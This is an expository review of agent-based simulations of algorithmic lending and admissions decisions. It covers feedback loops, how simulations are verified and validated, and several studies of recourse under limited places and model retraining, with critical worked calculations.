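# Simulating the long-run effects of algorithmic decision systems, and how far the results can be trusted

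## What these simulations are and what can be claimed from them

An algorithmic decision system is software that scores people or places and decides, or helps decide, how an institution treats each of them. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, universities to rank applicants, and police forces to plan patrols. People respond to the decisions, and the institutions refit the software on newer records that the earlier decisions have altered. Outsiders can rarely watch this feedback loop for years or experiment on it, so researchers imitate it with agent-based simulations. In these programs, many simulated individuals follow stated rules over repeated rounds, and the researcher observes the aggregate result. How much anyone can conclude from a simulation depends on its rules and on the kind of claim it is meant to support.

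### The decision loop

A loan application shows the steps. A lender has records of past borrowers' features (income, debts, credit history) and whether each borrower repaid. It uses these records to fit a model that estimates an applicant's probability of repayment from their features. Suppose a new applicant scores 0.72 and the decision threshold, the minimum score for acceptance, is 0.75. The lender turns her down. She may give up, pay off a credit card and reapply, or open two more credit lines because someone told her that this raises a score. If the lender offers algorithmic recourse, meaning that it tells rejected applicants which changes would earn acceptance, she may follow the advice and reapply. Meanwhile, the accepted applicants repay or default, and the lender adds their features and outcomes to its records. At the end of the year, the lender retrains the model, refitting it on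 the newer data, and uses it to score the next year's applicants.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) write this chain in symbols in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. A person has an underlying trait θ, here her real capacity to repay. The lender sees only her features x and, later, her outcome y, both imperfect measurements of θ. The model f gives a prediction ŷ = f(x), and the lender accepts her (d = 1) when ŷ reaches the threshold. After a delay, the pair (x, y) joins the training data. From a review of 24 papers, they sort the ways the decision d can affect the rest of the chain into five feedback loops, all of which can occur in lending.

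| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | A group with many rejections stops applying | Some groups are missing from the data |
| Individual | The trait θ | A loan, or the lack of one, changes a person's real ability to repay | Past treatment creates real differences between groups |
| Feature | The features x | Repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it | The features misstate the trait |
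| Outcome | The outcome y | A high predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier | The outcome misstates the trait |
| Model | The training data | The lender sees repayment only from people it lent to | Some groups are missing from the data |

Some of these loops have a strategic version, which Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, in which people act on purpose to get a better decision. A student who studies until she is better prepared changes θ, while one who only practises the entrance test changes x. Pagan and colleagues observe that modellers often blur the two by writing that people improve their qualifications when they mean only that the measured features go up. The distinction matters a great deal for recourse because it determines whether the people who follow the advice will repay.

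Pagan and colleagues also ran small simulations of an online platform with a thousand users that recommends a single item and retrains after every round. On a scale from 0 to 1, interest in the item averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, and the platform recommends it to users whose predicted chance of clicking exceeds one half. In one version, users who get no recommendation leave. A newcomer replaces each of them and is more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 within 10,000 steps and stays there.

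A rough calculation from the published settings suggests that the exit rule alone is enough to leave group 2 with a small share of the places, although the entry rule, under which the larger group attracts more of its own kind, looks like the cause. With a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.15, about 9 percent of group 2 has an interest above one half, against about 91 percent of group 1. If everyone below that mark eventually leaves, group 2 ends up with roughly 9 percent of the places, even when newcomers come from both groups in equal numbers.

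Feedback can also remove a bias. In another version, the two groups have the same average interest, but the platform at first underestimates group 2's by 0.2. New clicks gradually correct the estimate, and after 50,000 steps the error is almost gone. This result too comes from the author's rule, which feeds accurate information about users' interests back into the features.

### Why records and live experiments leave gaps

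A lender's existing records come from one population under one past policy. In *Multiversal Simulacra*, Ekstrand (2021) makes the same point about recommender systems, arguing that a dataset reflects particular users interacting with particular algorithms, and that two datasets usually differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the difference that matters. Lending records also lack outcomes for rejected applicants, and analysis cannot establish with certainty whether they would have repaid. The same gap exists in hiring, where employers see the work only of people they hired, and in policing, where patrols record crime in the places they visit.

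The lender could fill part of the gap with a live experiment, for instance by lending to a random sample of people below its threshold. That costs money and leaves people with debts that the lender expects many of them to default on. Anti-discrimination law also limits how far a lender may vary its treatment of groups for the sake of a study. A lender that retrains once a year would need ten years to complete ten rounds. Randomising applicants within one bank would not isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because the bank would retrain the same model on data from both treated and untreated applicants. A clean test would have to randomise whole banks. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) points out that simulations are easier to run than long studies of real users, give the researcher close control and put no participant at risk.

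Ekstrand arranges the available methods on a scale from fixed data through resampled data and synthetic data to full simulation. Each step gives more control over conditions but relies less on observed behaviour. A common compromise is the semi-synthetic simulation, which starts from real records but uses rules to generate people's later behaviour.

### What the author has to specify

The modeller makes at least seven choices before the first round. The *starting population* may come from real records or from a formula. The *behaviour rule* sets how people respond to a decision: whether a rejected applicant tries again, how much effort she makes, and how exactly she follows advice.

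The *label rule* determines which outcome the program records for each person when the lender retrains. A real bank gets these labels from borrowers, who repay or default, but whoever writes a simulation has to specify them. One author may count everyone who reaches the threshold as creditworthy from then on. Another may leave people's underlying ability to repay unchanged, so that someone who only improved her features defaults as often as before. Readers who skip the label rule in the methods section can easily mistake an assumption about who repays for a finding.

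*Capacity* determines whether the lender accepts everyone above the threshold or can make only a set number of loans. *Entry and exit* determine whether the population is open, with new individuals arriving during the simulation, or closed, with the same individuals throughout. The *update schedule* determines when the model is retrained and on which records. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), describes "greedy" schedules, which update and redeploy the model on each new batch of data, and "lazy" ones, which gather several rounds of data before redeploying. Some well-known models stop after one round of response and never retrain, on the grounds that other influences may dominate over longer periods.

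The last choice is the *outcome measure*, such as the repayment rate, a group's acceptance rate, or the effort people spent. It can matter as much as any behaviour rule. When Winecoff and colleagues replicated a recommender simulation, they reversed its conclusion by changing one line in how they measured the result.

A prediction or recommendation is called performative when it changes the data later used to judge it. This is one kind of distribution shift, a change over time in people's features or in how those features relate to outcomes. Events unrelated to the predictions, such as a recession, can also cause distribution shift. Theorists have proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions when the shift is purely performative, but most simulations also include people who enter and leave, or a limited number of places.

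### Three uses

The least demanding use of these simulations is to show that a mechanism can produce an effect. The classic case is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation of residential segregation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) uses as its example of the agent-based method. Agents of two colours occupy the squares of a chessboard. Each has a preference about how many of its neighbours share its colour, and moves if too few do. Each move changes other agents' neighbourhoods, which can prompt them to move too. Even mild preferences sorted the board into separate blocks.

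Schelling's board leaves out almost everything in a housing market, including prices, landlords and laws. Winecoff and colleagues regard this bareness as the study's strength, because it leaves a single preference as the only possible cause of the pattern. Schelling had to show that the preference was sufficient to produce the pattern, and he did. This doesn't establish that the preference explains the map of any actual city, since discrimination by landlords could produce a similar map. Likewise, a simulation in which a lender slowly shuts out a group by retraining its model shows only that this can happen, and a lender may reasonably want to check for it.

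Comparing options under stated assumptions is a more demanding use of a simulation. A researcher might run two thresholds, or two forms of recourse, through the same simulated population and rank them. The ranking is useful if it holds when the uncertain assumptions are changed, even if every absolute number is wrong. For example, in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI developers, 51 consumer segments, funders and a regulator over 40 rounds. They compared public benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) with benchmarks that keep their questions and weightings private. Privacy narrowed the gap between test scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and acknowledge that the structure they built into the simulation partly defines the gap they measured.

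Forecasting a particular system is the most demanding use of a simulation. In 1957 the US Army Corps of Engineers built a hydraulic replica of San Francisco Bay to predict how large construction projects would affect its currents, sediment and salinity. The main reason, according to the Northern California Geological Society's *Army Corps of Engineers San Francisco Bay Model*, was the Reber Plan, which would have turned the bay into freshwater lakes. The replica covers 1.5 acres of a warehouse in Sausalito, and pumps drive a tidal cycle through it in 14 minutes, according to the Water Education Foundation's *Bay Model*. The engineers tuned it with measurements from the bay. Winecoff and colleagues recount that the tests indicated the proposed dam would not improve the water supply and would do disastrous ecological damage.

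Water in the Corps's replica obeys the same physics as water in the bay, and building a dam would not change that physics. No comparable laws ensure that simulated borrowers behave like real ones, and a new lending policy may change how real borrowers behave.

### Checking a simulation

Most of the vocabulary comes from the engineering literature. Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines verification as ensuring that the computer program correctly implements the intended model, and validation as establishing that the model is accurate enough for its purpose across the range of conditions where its users intend to apply it. A loan simulation with a bug in its retraining step fails verification. If the code is correct but the model assumes that every rejected applicant reapplies within a month, the simulation probably fails validation.

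Sargent divides the work further into conceptual validation, which concerns the theories and assumptions, operational validation, which concerns the output, and data validity, which concerns the records that went in. Some of the tests are simple. Modellers can check that lending stops when the threshold is set above the highest possible score, or ask loan officers whether the behaviour rule looks like what they see. Sargent also wants modellers to fix the accuracy they require before or very early in the model's development, which prevents them from accepting whatever fit they get. He judges validity for a particular purpose and set of conditions, so a model that is valid under one set can be invalid under another.

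Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters so that its output matches observed data. If a researcher adjusts the reapplication rate until the simulated default rate equals the real one, the match no longer tests the simulation, though it is easy to mistake for validation. Sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions systematically to see which ones change the result. Ekstrand explains that a conclusion that holds across a plausible range of assumptions does not require an exact account of how the data arose, while one that reverses after a modest change deserves little confidence.

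Two further terms, construct validity and external validity, come from the social sciences. Construct validity is about whether a measure captures what it stands for. *To be FAIR or RIGHT?* (Dehne, 2026) distinguishes it from reliability, which means getting the same result on repetition. Its example is a survey that forces respondents to answer in a certain way, so the results repeat perfectly but reveal nothing about opinions. Similarly, if the question is whether borrowers are better off, a simulation in which credit scores rise on every run may not answer it. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it.

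Ecologists, who have used agent-based models for decades, added two practices. The ODD protocol ("overview, design concepts, details"), by Volker Grimm and colleagues, is a standard template for describing such a model so that others can rebuild it. In pattern-oriented modelling, also associated with Grimm, a model must reproduce several observed patterns at once, at different scales. Many wrong models can match a single curve, but far fewer will also match, say, who reapplies, how long they wait and how their scores are spread.

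### Why a match with the past is not enough

A close match between a simulation's synthetic data and the empirical data is not enough to support a claim about a new policy, as an invented example shows. Dehne sets out a common view that such a match is both necessary and sufficient for a simulation study to be valid.

Suppose that 5 of every 100 borrowers are people whom the lender once rejected and who returned with higher scores. The other 95 repay at a rate of 90 percent. In simulation A, the returners have improved their finances and also repay at 90 percent. In simulation B, they have changed the inputs to their scores without improving their finances, and only 60 percent repay. Overall repayment is 90 percent in A and 88.5 percent in B, so a lender whose repayment rate moves by two points from year to year cannot tell from that rate which simulation is right. If the lender then starts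 to offer recourse and returners grow to 40 of every 100 borrowers, overall repayment stays at 90 percent in A but falls to 78 percent in B.

Both simulations matched the past because it contained very little of the behaviour on which they disagree. Ekstrand makes the general point in terms of possible worlds, where the same observations are compatible with many different accounts of what produced them. Tracking the people who return separately would help, but there are few of them under the old policy, and those who come back unprompted may differ from those who come back because the lender told them what to change.

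Economists call that last difficulty the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. Sargent describes a similar limit in engineering, where nobody can validate a theory of a system that does not yet exist because there is nothing to run the tests on. The same limit applies to a lending market with universal recourse, which does not yet exist.

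Simulation can still be useful for new policies. A simulation is a structural model, as Sargent notes elsewhere, which means it contains causal relationships, unlike a regression fitted purely to data. It can therefore at least represent a policy that nobody has tried. The philosopher Wendy Parker, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, proposes asking of any good result whether the simulation would probably have failed to produce it if the hypothesis were false. In the example above, the answer is no. A harder test would be to fit the simulation to data from before a real policy change and then, without adjusting it further, compare its forecast with what happened.

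### Experiment or argument

Philosophers have disagreed for a quarter of a century about whether a simulation is more like an experiment or a theoretical argument. The answer affects how urgently the simulation's author needs outside data.

Winecoff and colleagues argue on practical grounds for treating simulations as experiments. A researcher who simulates a recommender system manipulates one variable, holds the others fixed and measures the effect, so the standards of experimental work should apply: agreed measures, open methods and replicable results. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, goes further and holds that simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense, because the researcher intervenes on a physical system, the computer. Margaret Morrison adds a comparison with particle physics, where much of what counts as experimenting consists of varying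 parameters and inputs after the measurements have been taken.

Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, replies that a simulation can yield only what its premises logically imply. Only experiments and measurements gather new data about the world, and some experiments operate directly on the thing under study, which no simulation does. Arnold fears that researchers who call their simulations experiments will underestimate how much empirical validation the simulations need. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, agrees that simulations are not experiments. An experimenter intervenes on a system and observes how it reacts, whereas a person who simulates lending neither intervenes on borrowers nor observes any. Beisbart thinks simulations resemble experiments because they can, and often do, model possible experiments.

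In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) argues that calling a study an experiment or a simulation does not settle how good its evidence is. Her main case is Richard Lenski's experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists have used to draw conclusions about mutation rates in similar bacteria and about bursts of change in the fossil record. The experiment is the same in both cases, but its populations resemble those similar bacteria far more closely than they resemble the organisms in the fossil record. Parke also rejects the idea that only experiments can surprise researchers, because researchers cannot foresee everything that follows from their own code.

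Arnold's account is right on the most important point about decision loops. Running a lending simulation another thousand times adds no facts about what rejected borrowers do. The experimental standards are still useful, because no one can work out unaided what seven sets of rules will jointly produce over fifty rounds, and researchers can find out which rule produced the result by changing one at a time. Only data on borrowers can show whether real borrowers follow that rule.

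## Recourse when the number of places is limited

When a lender tells a rejected applicant to raise her score from 0.72 to 0.75, the advice is good only if 0.75 is still enough when she returns. It will be enough if the lender accepts everyone above a fixed threshold, but if the lender can make only a set number of loans, the threshold depends on who else applies, and many of the others may be following the same advice. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) built an agent-based simulation of this competition in *Setting the Right Expectations*, and other researchers have since adapted it.

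### One round of the simulation

The simulation begins with 100 applicants, each described by two features. A classifier turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, and the program ranks the applicants by score. The top ten get what they applied for, such as a loan, and leave the simulation permanently. This is a top-k rule with k = 10, and the lowest score among these ten becomes that round's decision threshold. Each of the other 90 receives a recommendation, which is the smallest change to their features that would have raised their score to the threshold. Some of them act on it, new applicants arrive, and the program scores and ranks everyone again.

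Each run lasts 50 rounds, with a constant number of newcomers per round. Fonseca and colleagues tried every number from 8 to 12 and repeated each configuration with 20 random seeds.

Applicants leave only by winning a place, so a small difference between the number of newcomers and the number of places adds up over the rounds. With 10 newcomers a round, the pool stays at 100. With 12, it grows to 198 by the last round. With 8, it shrinks by two each round until the 46th, when only 10 applicants remain for the 10 places and all of them get in, whatever their score.

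### How applicants respond

The behaviour rule has two parts, adaptation and effort. Adaptation is how closely a person's change matches the advice. In the binary setting, an applicant either follows the recommendation exactly and lands on the old threshold, or does nothing. In the continuous setting, the program draws the change in score at random, so someone who needs 50 more credit-score points may gain 40 or 60.

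Effort is how likely a person is to act. With constant effort, each person's willingness to act is fixed, regardless of their distance from the threshold. People close to the threshold are more likely to act if effort is flexible. Fonseca and colleagues model this by setting a person's willingness to 1/(s − f(x)), where s is the threshold and f(x) is the person's score. Someone 0.05 below the threshold gets a value of 20, and someone 0.5 below gets 2. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the value always exceeds 1, so it must be a relative weight rather than a probability.

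The last parameter, g, applies to everyone and ranges from 0 to 1. Values near 1 mean acting on a recommendation is easy. In the binary setting, g is the probability that a rejected applicant acts.

### Recourse reliability

The main outcome measure is recourse reliability. Reapplicants who reached the previous round's threshold had reason to expect a place, and recourse reliability is the share of them who got one.

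Suppose there are 10 places. Five newcomers score above the old threshold, and eight reapplicants have followed their advice and score exactly at it. The newcomers take five places, leaving five for the eight reapplicants, so reliability is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. The threshold has not moved, because the tenth-highest score still equals the old threshold, so the three rejected reapplicants met the published standard and missed out only because of a tie.

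*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) gives a formula for this tie-break. If α is the share of the population that can be accepted, A is the share scoring above the threshold, and T is the share scoring exactly on it, then someone exactly on the threshold has a (α − A)/T chance of acceptance. With counts instead of shares, this is (10 − 5)/8.

Fonseca and colleagues also give a condition for a stable threshold. The expected number of applicants who score above the previous threshold must equal the number of places:

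E[number of applicants with f(x) > previous threshold] / k = 1

If more than k people score above the old threshold, it rises, and some of those who were promised a place don't get one. If fewer do, it falls, and the people who worked to reach it did more than they needed to. The condition makes sense when no two scores are equal, but it can fail when there are ties. In the example, only five people score above the old threshold, so the ratio is 0.5, yet the threshold doesn't change. When ties are possible, the threshold stays the same if fewer than k people score above it and at least k score at or above it (here 5 and 13).

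A stable threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the advice is reliable. The advice is guaranteed to be reliable only if at most k people, including newcomers, reach the old threshold.

### What the runs produced

With binary adaptation and constant effort, the threshold barely moved in nearly all configurations, but reliability tended to fall in every one. Reliability was close to zero where g was about 0.5 or higher and at least nine newcomers arrived each round.

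A rough calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose g = 0.5, there are 10 newcomers, and every rejected applicant draws a new chance of acting each round. After the first round, about 45 of the 90 rejected applicants move up to the threshold. About one newcomer in ten scores above it, which leaves nine places for 45 people, a reliability of 20 percent. The 36 who lose the tie are still on the threshold in the next round, when about 27 others join them, so 63 people compete for nine places and reliability drops to 14 percent. It settles near 11 percent. The threshold never moves, because someone exactly on it always takes the last place.

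The exact ties come from the binary rule, and real applicants would rarely get identical scores. But the crowding would remain even without ties. If the 45 people overshot the threshold by slightly different amounts, the threshold would rise and most of them would still not get a place.

With continuous adaptation and constant effort, reliability swung widely from round to round, with no steady trend. The threshold always fell when there were only 8 or 9 newcomers, as expected with a shrinking pool. Flexible effort generally made reliability and the threshold less volatile, though not in every configuration. Other things equal, reliability was lower with binary than with continuous adaptation, and lower with flexible than with constant effort. Fonseca and colleagues suspect that flexible effort makes the competition harder because the people nearest the threshold cross it more often. They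 left out the combination of binary adaptation and flexible effort because they thought it added nothing new.

The paper defines values of g near 1 as easier to act on, but its summary of the results treats a higher g as greater difficulty and concludes that reliability falls as recourse gets harder. The definition is the one to follow, since it agrees with the formula for the binary setting. Under that definition, reliability falls as recourse gets easier, because more people reach the threshold while the number of places stays the same.

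The effect of newcomers is also unclear. The paper reports lower reliability with fewer newcomers for continuous adaptation with flexible effort, but its summary reports lower reliability with more. The summary seems more plausible, because the pool shrinks and competition eases each round when places outnumber newcomers.

### Which assumptions matter

Both features are drawn independently from the same bell curve, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of a third. People with higher incomes usually have better credit histories, so real scores would be more spread out and more people would start far below the threshold.

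More strangely, the program assigns the training labels at random, without looking at the features. The classifier is a logistic regression, so the weight it gives each feature is due to chance. The crowding result still holds, because it requires only a ranking and a fixed number of places. But scores in this simulation don't predict who would repay a loan or finish a degree. The random labels also affect behaviour in the flexible setting, where willingness depends on the gap between a person's score and the threshold, because the weights determine the size of that gap.

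Fonseca and colleagues name model drift and competition as reasons why advice loses its value, but their experiments include only competition. The threshold moves because the group of applicants changes. The experiments do not examine what happens when the lender retrains its model on people who followed its advice.

The simulation also has no rule for determining whether successful applicants repay. They leave the simulation before that outcome is known, so it cannot show whether a lender would gain or lose by making its advice more reliable.

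The simulation assumes that nobody gives up, which has a large effect on the pool. Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2024) defend this assumption in *The Game Of Recourse*, an interactive version of the simulation, on the grounds that people who drop out do not affect the threshold. That is true of people who would have stayed below it anyway, but not of those who would have improved enough to compete. It is also false when there are so few newcomers that the threshold falls to the level of people who never improved.

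### Are the inputs easy to measure?

Fonseca and colleagues suggest that banks and universities could use the simulation to tell applicants how likely a recommended change is to succeed by a given date. The forecast requires the number of newcomers, the number of people who reapply and how much the reapplicants improve, which they say "can all be easily measured in practice".

This is often true of the two counts. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), for example, publishes them for US medical schools, where places are limited. Its *2025 Fall Applicant, Matriculant, and Enrollment Data Tables* (2025) list 41,830 first-time applicants for 2025–26. HealthLeaders' *U.S. med schools enroll 100K students in 2025, record number* (2025) reports 54,699 applicants in all and 23,440 entering students.

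These figures are very different from those of the simulated pool. There were about 1.8 newcomers for every place, while the simulation goes no higher than 1.2. Reapplicants made up less than a quarter of the medical applicants, compared with 90 percent of the simulated pool when there is one newcomer per place. Most of that difference comes from applicants who do not reapply. There were fewer than 13,000 reapplicants in 2025, but the growth rates in the AAMC's announcement imply that about 29,000 applicants did not enrol the year before. Fewer than half of those can have reapplied straight away, whereas all of them would have in the simulation.

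The number of newcomers also varies. First-time applications rose by 21 percent in 2021–22 and fell by 17 percent the following year. Swings of that size could move a threshold more than recourse does, and an applicant who received a probability in 2020 would have had no warning of them.

How much people improve is hard to estimate. A medical school can compare a reapplicant's old and new test scores, but the Lucas critique implies that the gains it finds may not hold once applicants receive precise instructions. *The Game Of Recourse*, a later paper by the same researchers (Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich), also casts doubt on such estimates. It says that no public dataset on recourse exists and that "we know very little about how people behave" when they receive it.

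Even the standard example of a bank that offers recourse to rejected borrowers does not seem to exist outside the research literature, according to Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*. The closest thing they found is the list of reason codes that US lenders give rejected applicants. One code is for having too many bank cards with high balances relative to their limits, but it doesn't specify how many is too many or how far the balances would have to fall.

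### Two groups with unequal starting points

Bell and colleagues used the same framework to ask whether competition affects two groups equally when one starts behind. They kept the top-k rule, the two features and the steady arrival of newcomers, again with no dropout, and chose continuous adaptation with flexible effort. They enlarged the population to 1,000 applicants, with 100 places and 100 newcomers per round, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 20 rounds each.

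The later version also replaces the classifier trained on random labels with a fixed score, the plain average of the two features. It breaks ties in favor of whoever has been trying longest, which would help some of the people stuck at the threshold in the earlier version.

The strongest applicants in both groups come from the same distribution. The rest of the disadvantaged group start zero to three standard deviations lower than their counterparts. Because the top applicants are alike, the two groups win places at nearly equal rates, so demographic parity, a standard fairness check that compares acceptance rates, shows no problem.

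Bell and colleagues measured the effort and time that people rejected at first needed before they were accepted. The effort ratio is the average total effort of the disadvantaged group's successful reapplicants divided by the same average for the advantaged group. The delay is the number of extra rounds the disadvantaged group needed.

| Starting gap (standard deviations) | Effort ratio, equal effort per round | Delay, equal effort per round | Effort ratio, disadvantaged group's effort doubled | Delay, disadvantaged group's effort doubled |
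|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.06 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 1.25 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.43 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.61 | −0.17 |

The effort ratio grows with the starting gap and hardly changes when the disadvantaged group works twice as hard per round. This is because effort here means improvement in score, so a successful person's total effort is roughly the distance from her starting score to the threshold, however many rounds she takes to cover it. A group that starts further away has to cover more distance, so the ratio largely reflects the starting gap that the researchers chose.

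The delay is more informative. With equal effort, a gap of three standard deviations delays the disadvantaged group by about a round and a half. Doubling their effort removes the delay. Bell and colleagues conclude that extra effort saves no significant time and may not be enough to overcome a poor start. Their figures support the narrower claim that people who start far behind must improve about twice as fast to avoid the delay.

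The proposed remedy is to divide the places between the groups in proportion to size, so that people compete only within their own group. With equal effort and the largest gap, this cut the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.21 and the delay from 1.57 rounds to 0.04. The drop in delay is almost automatic, because two queues of equal length, each with 50 places and 50 newcomers a round, move at about the same speed whoever is in them.

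When the disadvantaged group worked twice as hard, the remedy raised the effort ratio at every gap, from 1.25 to 1.48, for example, when the gap was one standard deviation. Bell and colleagues describe this case as an improvement over doing nothing, but the remedy improved only the delay.

### Advice that is meant to last

In both studies, people are told to aim for the most recent threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) instead trains software to choose a target score that will still earn acceptance for a set number of rounds, T. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Here, one component picks the target score for the round, and another works out which features each rejected person should change to reach it.

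They kept the fixed number of places, the newcomers, the independent features and a scoring model that is never retrained, but changed most of the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Fonseca and colleagues | Bell and colleagues | Ceccon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at the start | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Places per round | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| Newcomers per round | 8 to 12 | 100 | 10 |
| Features | 2 | 2, with lower averages for one group | 10 |
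| Score | Logistic regression on random labels | Average of the features | Logistic regression on labels tied to the features |
| Who leaves | Winners | Winners | Winners and people who give up |
| When rejected people return | Next round | Next round | Within T rounds |
| Outcome after acceptance | None | None | None |

In the new behaviour rule, people are more likely to give up the further they are from the target and the more often they have failed. Some features are harder to change than others, and larger changes succeed less often. People who have carried out more of the advice return sooner. Ceccon and colleagues cite research on medical school reapplicants to support the discouragement effect, but they devised the formulas themselves.

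Aiming for the last threshold gave a reliability of about 0.4 in this environment. The trained software could reach 0.95, but this lowered recourse feasibility, the share of recently rejected people who return having fully carried out the advice. At a reliability of 0.95, feasibility was 0.71 with T = 1 and changes relatively easy to make. It fell to 0.45 when the advice had to last five rounds, and to 0.25 when changes were also harder. A simpler method that always adds a safety margin to the last threshold had lower feasibility in all three cases (0.57, 0.36 and 0.16).

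The software did better partly because it sometimes lowered the target. In one short run, it recommended a target of 0.60 just after a round with a threshold of 0.63. The next threshold was 0.60, and everyone who had reached the target got in.

The most realistic test took applicants' starting features from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan records, and added similar synthetic applicants. Advice to aim for the last threshold had a feasibility of 0.78, meaning that 78 of every 100 rejected applicants carried it out, and a reliability of 0.43, meaning that 43% of those who did so won a place. Advice from the trained software had a feasibility of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.89. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough count of the people who succeed by following the advice, about 34 of every 100 rejected applicants with the last threshold and 36 with the software. About 44 reach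 the target but miss out on a place with the last threshold, compared with 4 with the software.

So the better advice barely changes how many people get in, because the number of places is fixed. Instead, it means that far fewer people meet a target and then find it was too low. But 60 of the 100 now fail to carry out the advice fully and return, compared with 22 before. Some of them will have tried and fallen short, and the reliability figure does not include their effort.

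Ceccon and colleagues describe the advice as guaranteed for T rounds, but the figures are averages from simulated runs, and they acknowledge that their learning method is not proven to reach the best solution. The software was also trained on the kind of simulated applicant it later faced. The component that recommends changes had 23,000 training episodes and was given the formula linking a feature's difficulty to the chance of success, so it only had to estimate the difficulties. A lender would have to learn from real applicants, some of whom would receive poor advice in the meantime. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that advice can expire even without competition, because the world it was based on changes.

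Jabbari studied a single round of competition, with starting features from four real datasets and two synthetic ones. When everyone was told to aim for the original threshold, their effort hardly raised their acceptance rate above that of people who did nothing. The real data add little to this finding because it follows from a rule about who competes. In this version of the simulation, the people accepted at first stay in the competition and keep their scores. They already fill every place, so someone who only matches the lowest score among them has essentially no chance.

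Higher targets helped, and so did withholding advice from some people. On one of the synthetic datasets, advising everyone able to follow the advice, instead of a selected group, raised the acceptance rate only from 13.9 to 14.4 percent and more than doubled the effort spent on failed attempts. However, the selection can favor one group over another. On a dataset of US incomes, the method advised 84 percent of the eligible men and 67 percent of the eligible women, and it raised men's acceptance rate by twice as much as women's.

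Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, match rejected applicants to several lenders with limited capacity and let a central planner move capacity towards the lenders whose requirements are easiest to meet. This reduces the total effort recourse takes, but some applicants still get no place if there are fewer places in total than applicants.

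## Recourse followed by retraining: two simulations with opposite results

In the simulations of limited places, the scoring model never changed. A real lender would eventually retrain it on records that include people who had changed their features on the lender's advice. This can move the decision boundary, which separates the combinations of features that the model accepts from those it rejects.

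*Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) found that retraining after recourse moved the decision boundary towards the rejected group, which made acceptance easier and the model less accurate. *Understanding Endogenous Data Drift in Adaptive Models with Recourse-Seeking Users* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard rose until the model accepted almost nobody from the original population. The two simulations use different rules to label people as qualified. This difference alone can move the boundary in opposite directions, but the studies also differ in other ways.

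### How the two programs run

Altmeyer and colleagues start with a classifier trained on people from two classes, for example borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted. In each of 50 rounds, the program picks 5 percent of the rejected class at random. A recourse generator, an algorithm that searches for changes that would flip the model's decision, produces new features for each of them, and they adopt these features exactly. The program then moves them into the accepted class and retrains the classifier, starting from its previous weights and making ten passes over the data. The population is closed, so recourse is the only thing that changes the data.

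The 5 percent applies to whoever is still in the rejected class. If every recommendation works, about 8 percent of the original rejected class (0.95 to the power of 50) remains there at the end. If the two classes started out equal in size, the accepted class would then contain 96 percent of the dataset. In the experiments on real data, a somewhat smaller share of people received recourse.

The team compared five generators. The simplest, Wachter, is named after the lead author of the 2017 paper that proposed it and looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Greedy changes the features in whatever direction raises the model's confidence fastest, and DiCE offers several options that differ as much as possible. REVISE and CLUE use a separate neural network that first learns a compressed description of real records, called a latent space. They then search within that space so that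 their recommendations resemble people who could exist.

They tested these generators with three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a small neural network and an ensemble of five such networks. Four of the datasets are synthetic, with 1,000 points and two features each. The other three are samples of 5,000 real records each. Two of these cover borrowers, and the third, California Housing, covers census districts. For the housing data, the classifier predicts whether a district's median house price is above the state midpoint. A census district cannot receive recourse, so this dataset tests only whether the same dynamics appear in other real data. Each experiment ran five times with the same training and test split, so the variation between runs mainly reflects who happened to receive recourse.

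Liu and colleagues start each round by drawing a pool of people. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Robust Model Evolution with Algorithmic Recourse* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), half come from the previous round's pool and half from the original population. Some of those who score below 0.5 take recourse. They weigh a higher score against the effort required, measured as the sum of the squared changes to their features, with more weight on features that are harder to change. The program then ranks the whole pool by the current model's scores, labels the top half accepted and the bottom half rejected, and retrains the model on those labels.

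| Setting | Altmeyer and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Closed | Half carried over, half redrawn |
| Places | Unlimited | Half the pool |
| Who takes recourse | 5 percent of the rejected class per round | A random share of those scoring below 0.5 |
| Label for someone who took recourse | Always qualified | Qualified if in the top half of the model's own ranking |
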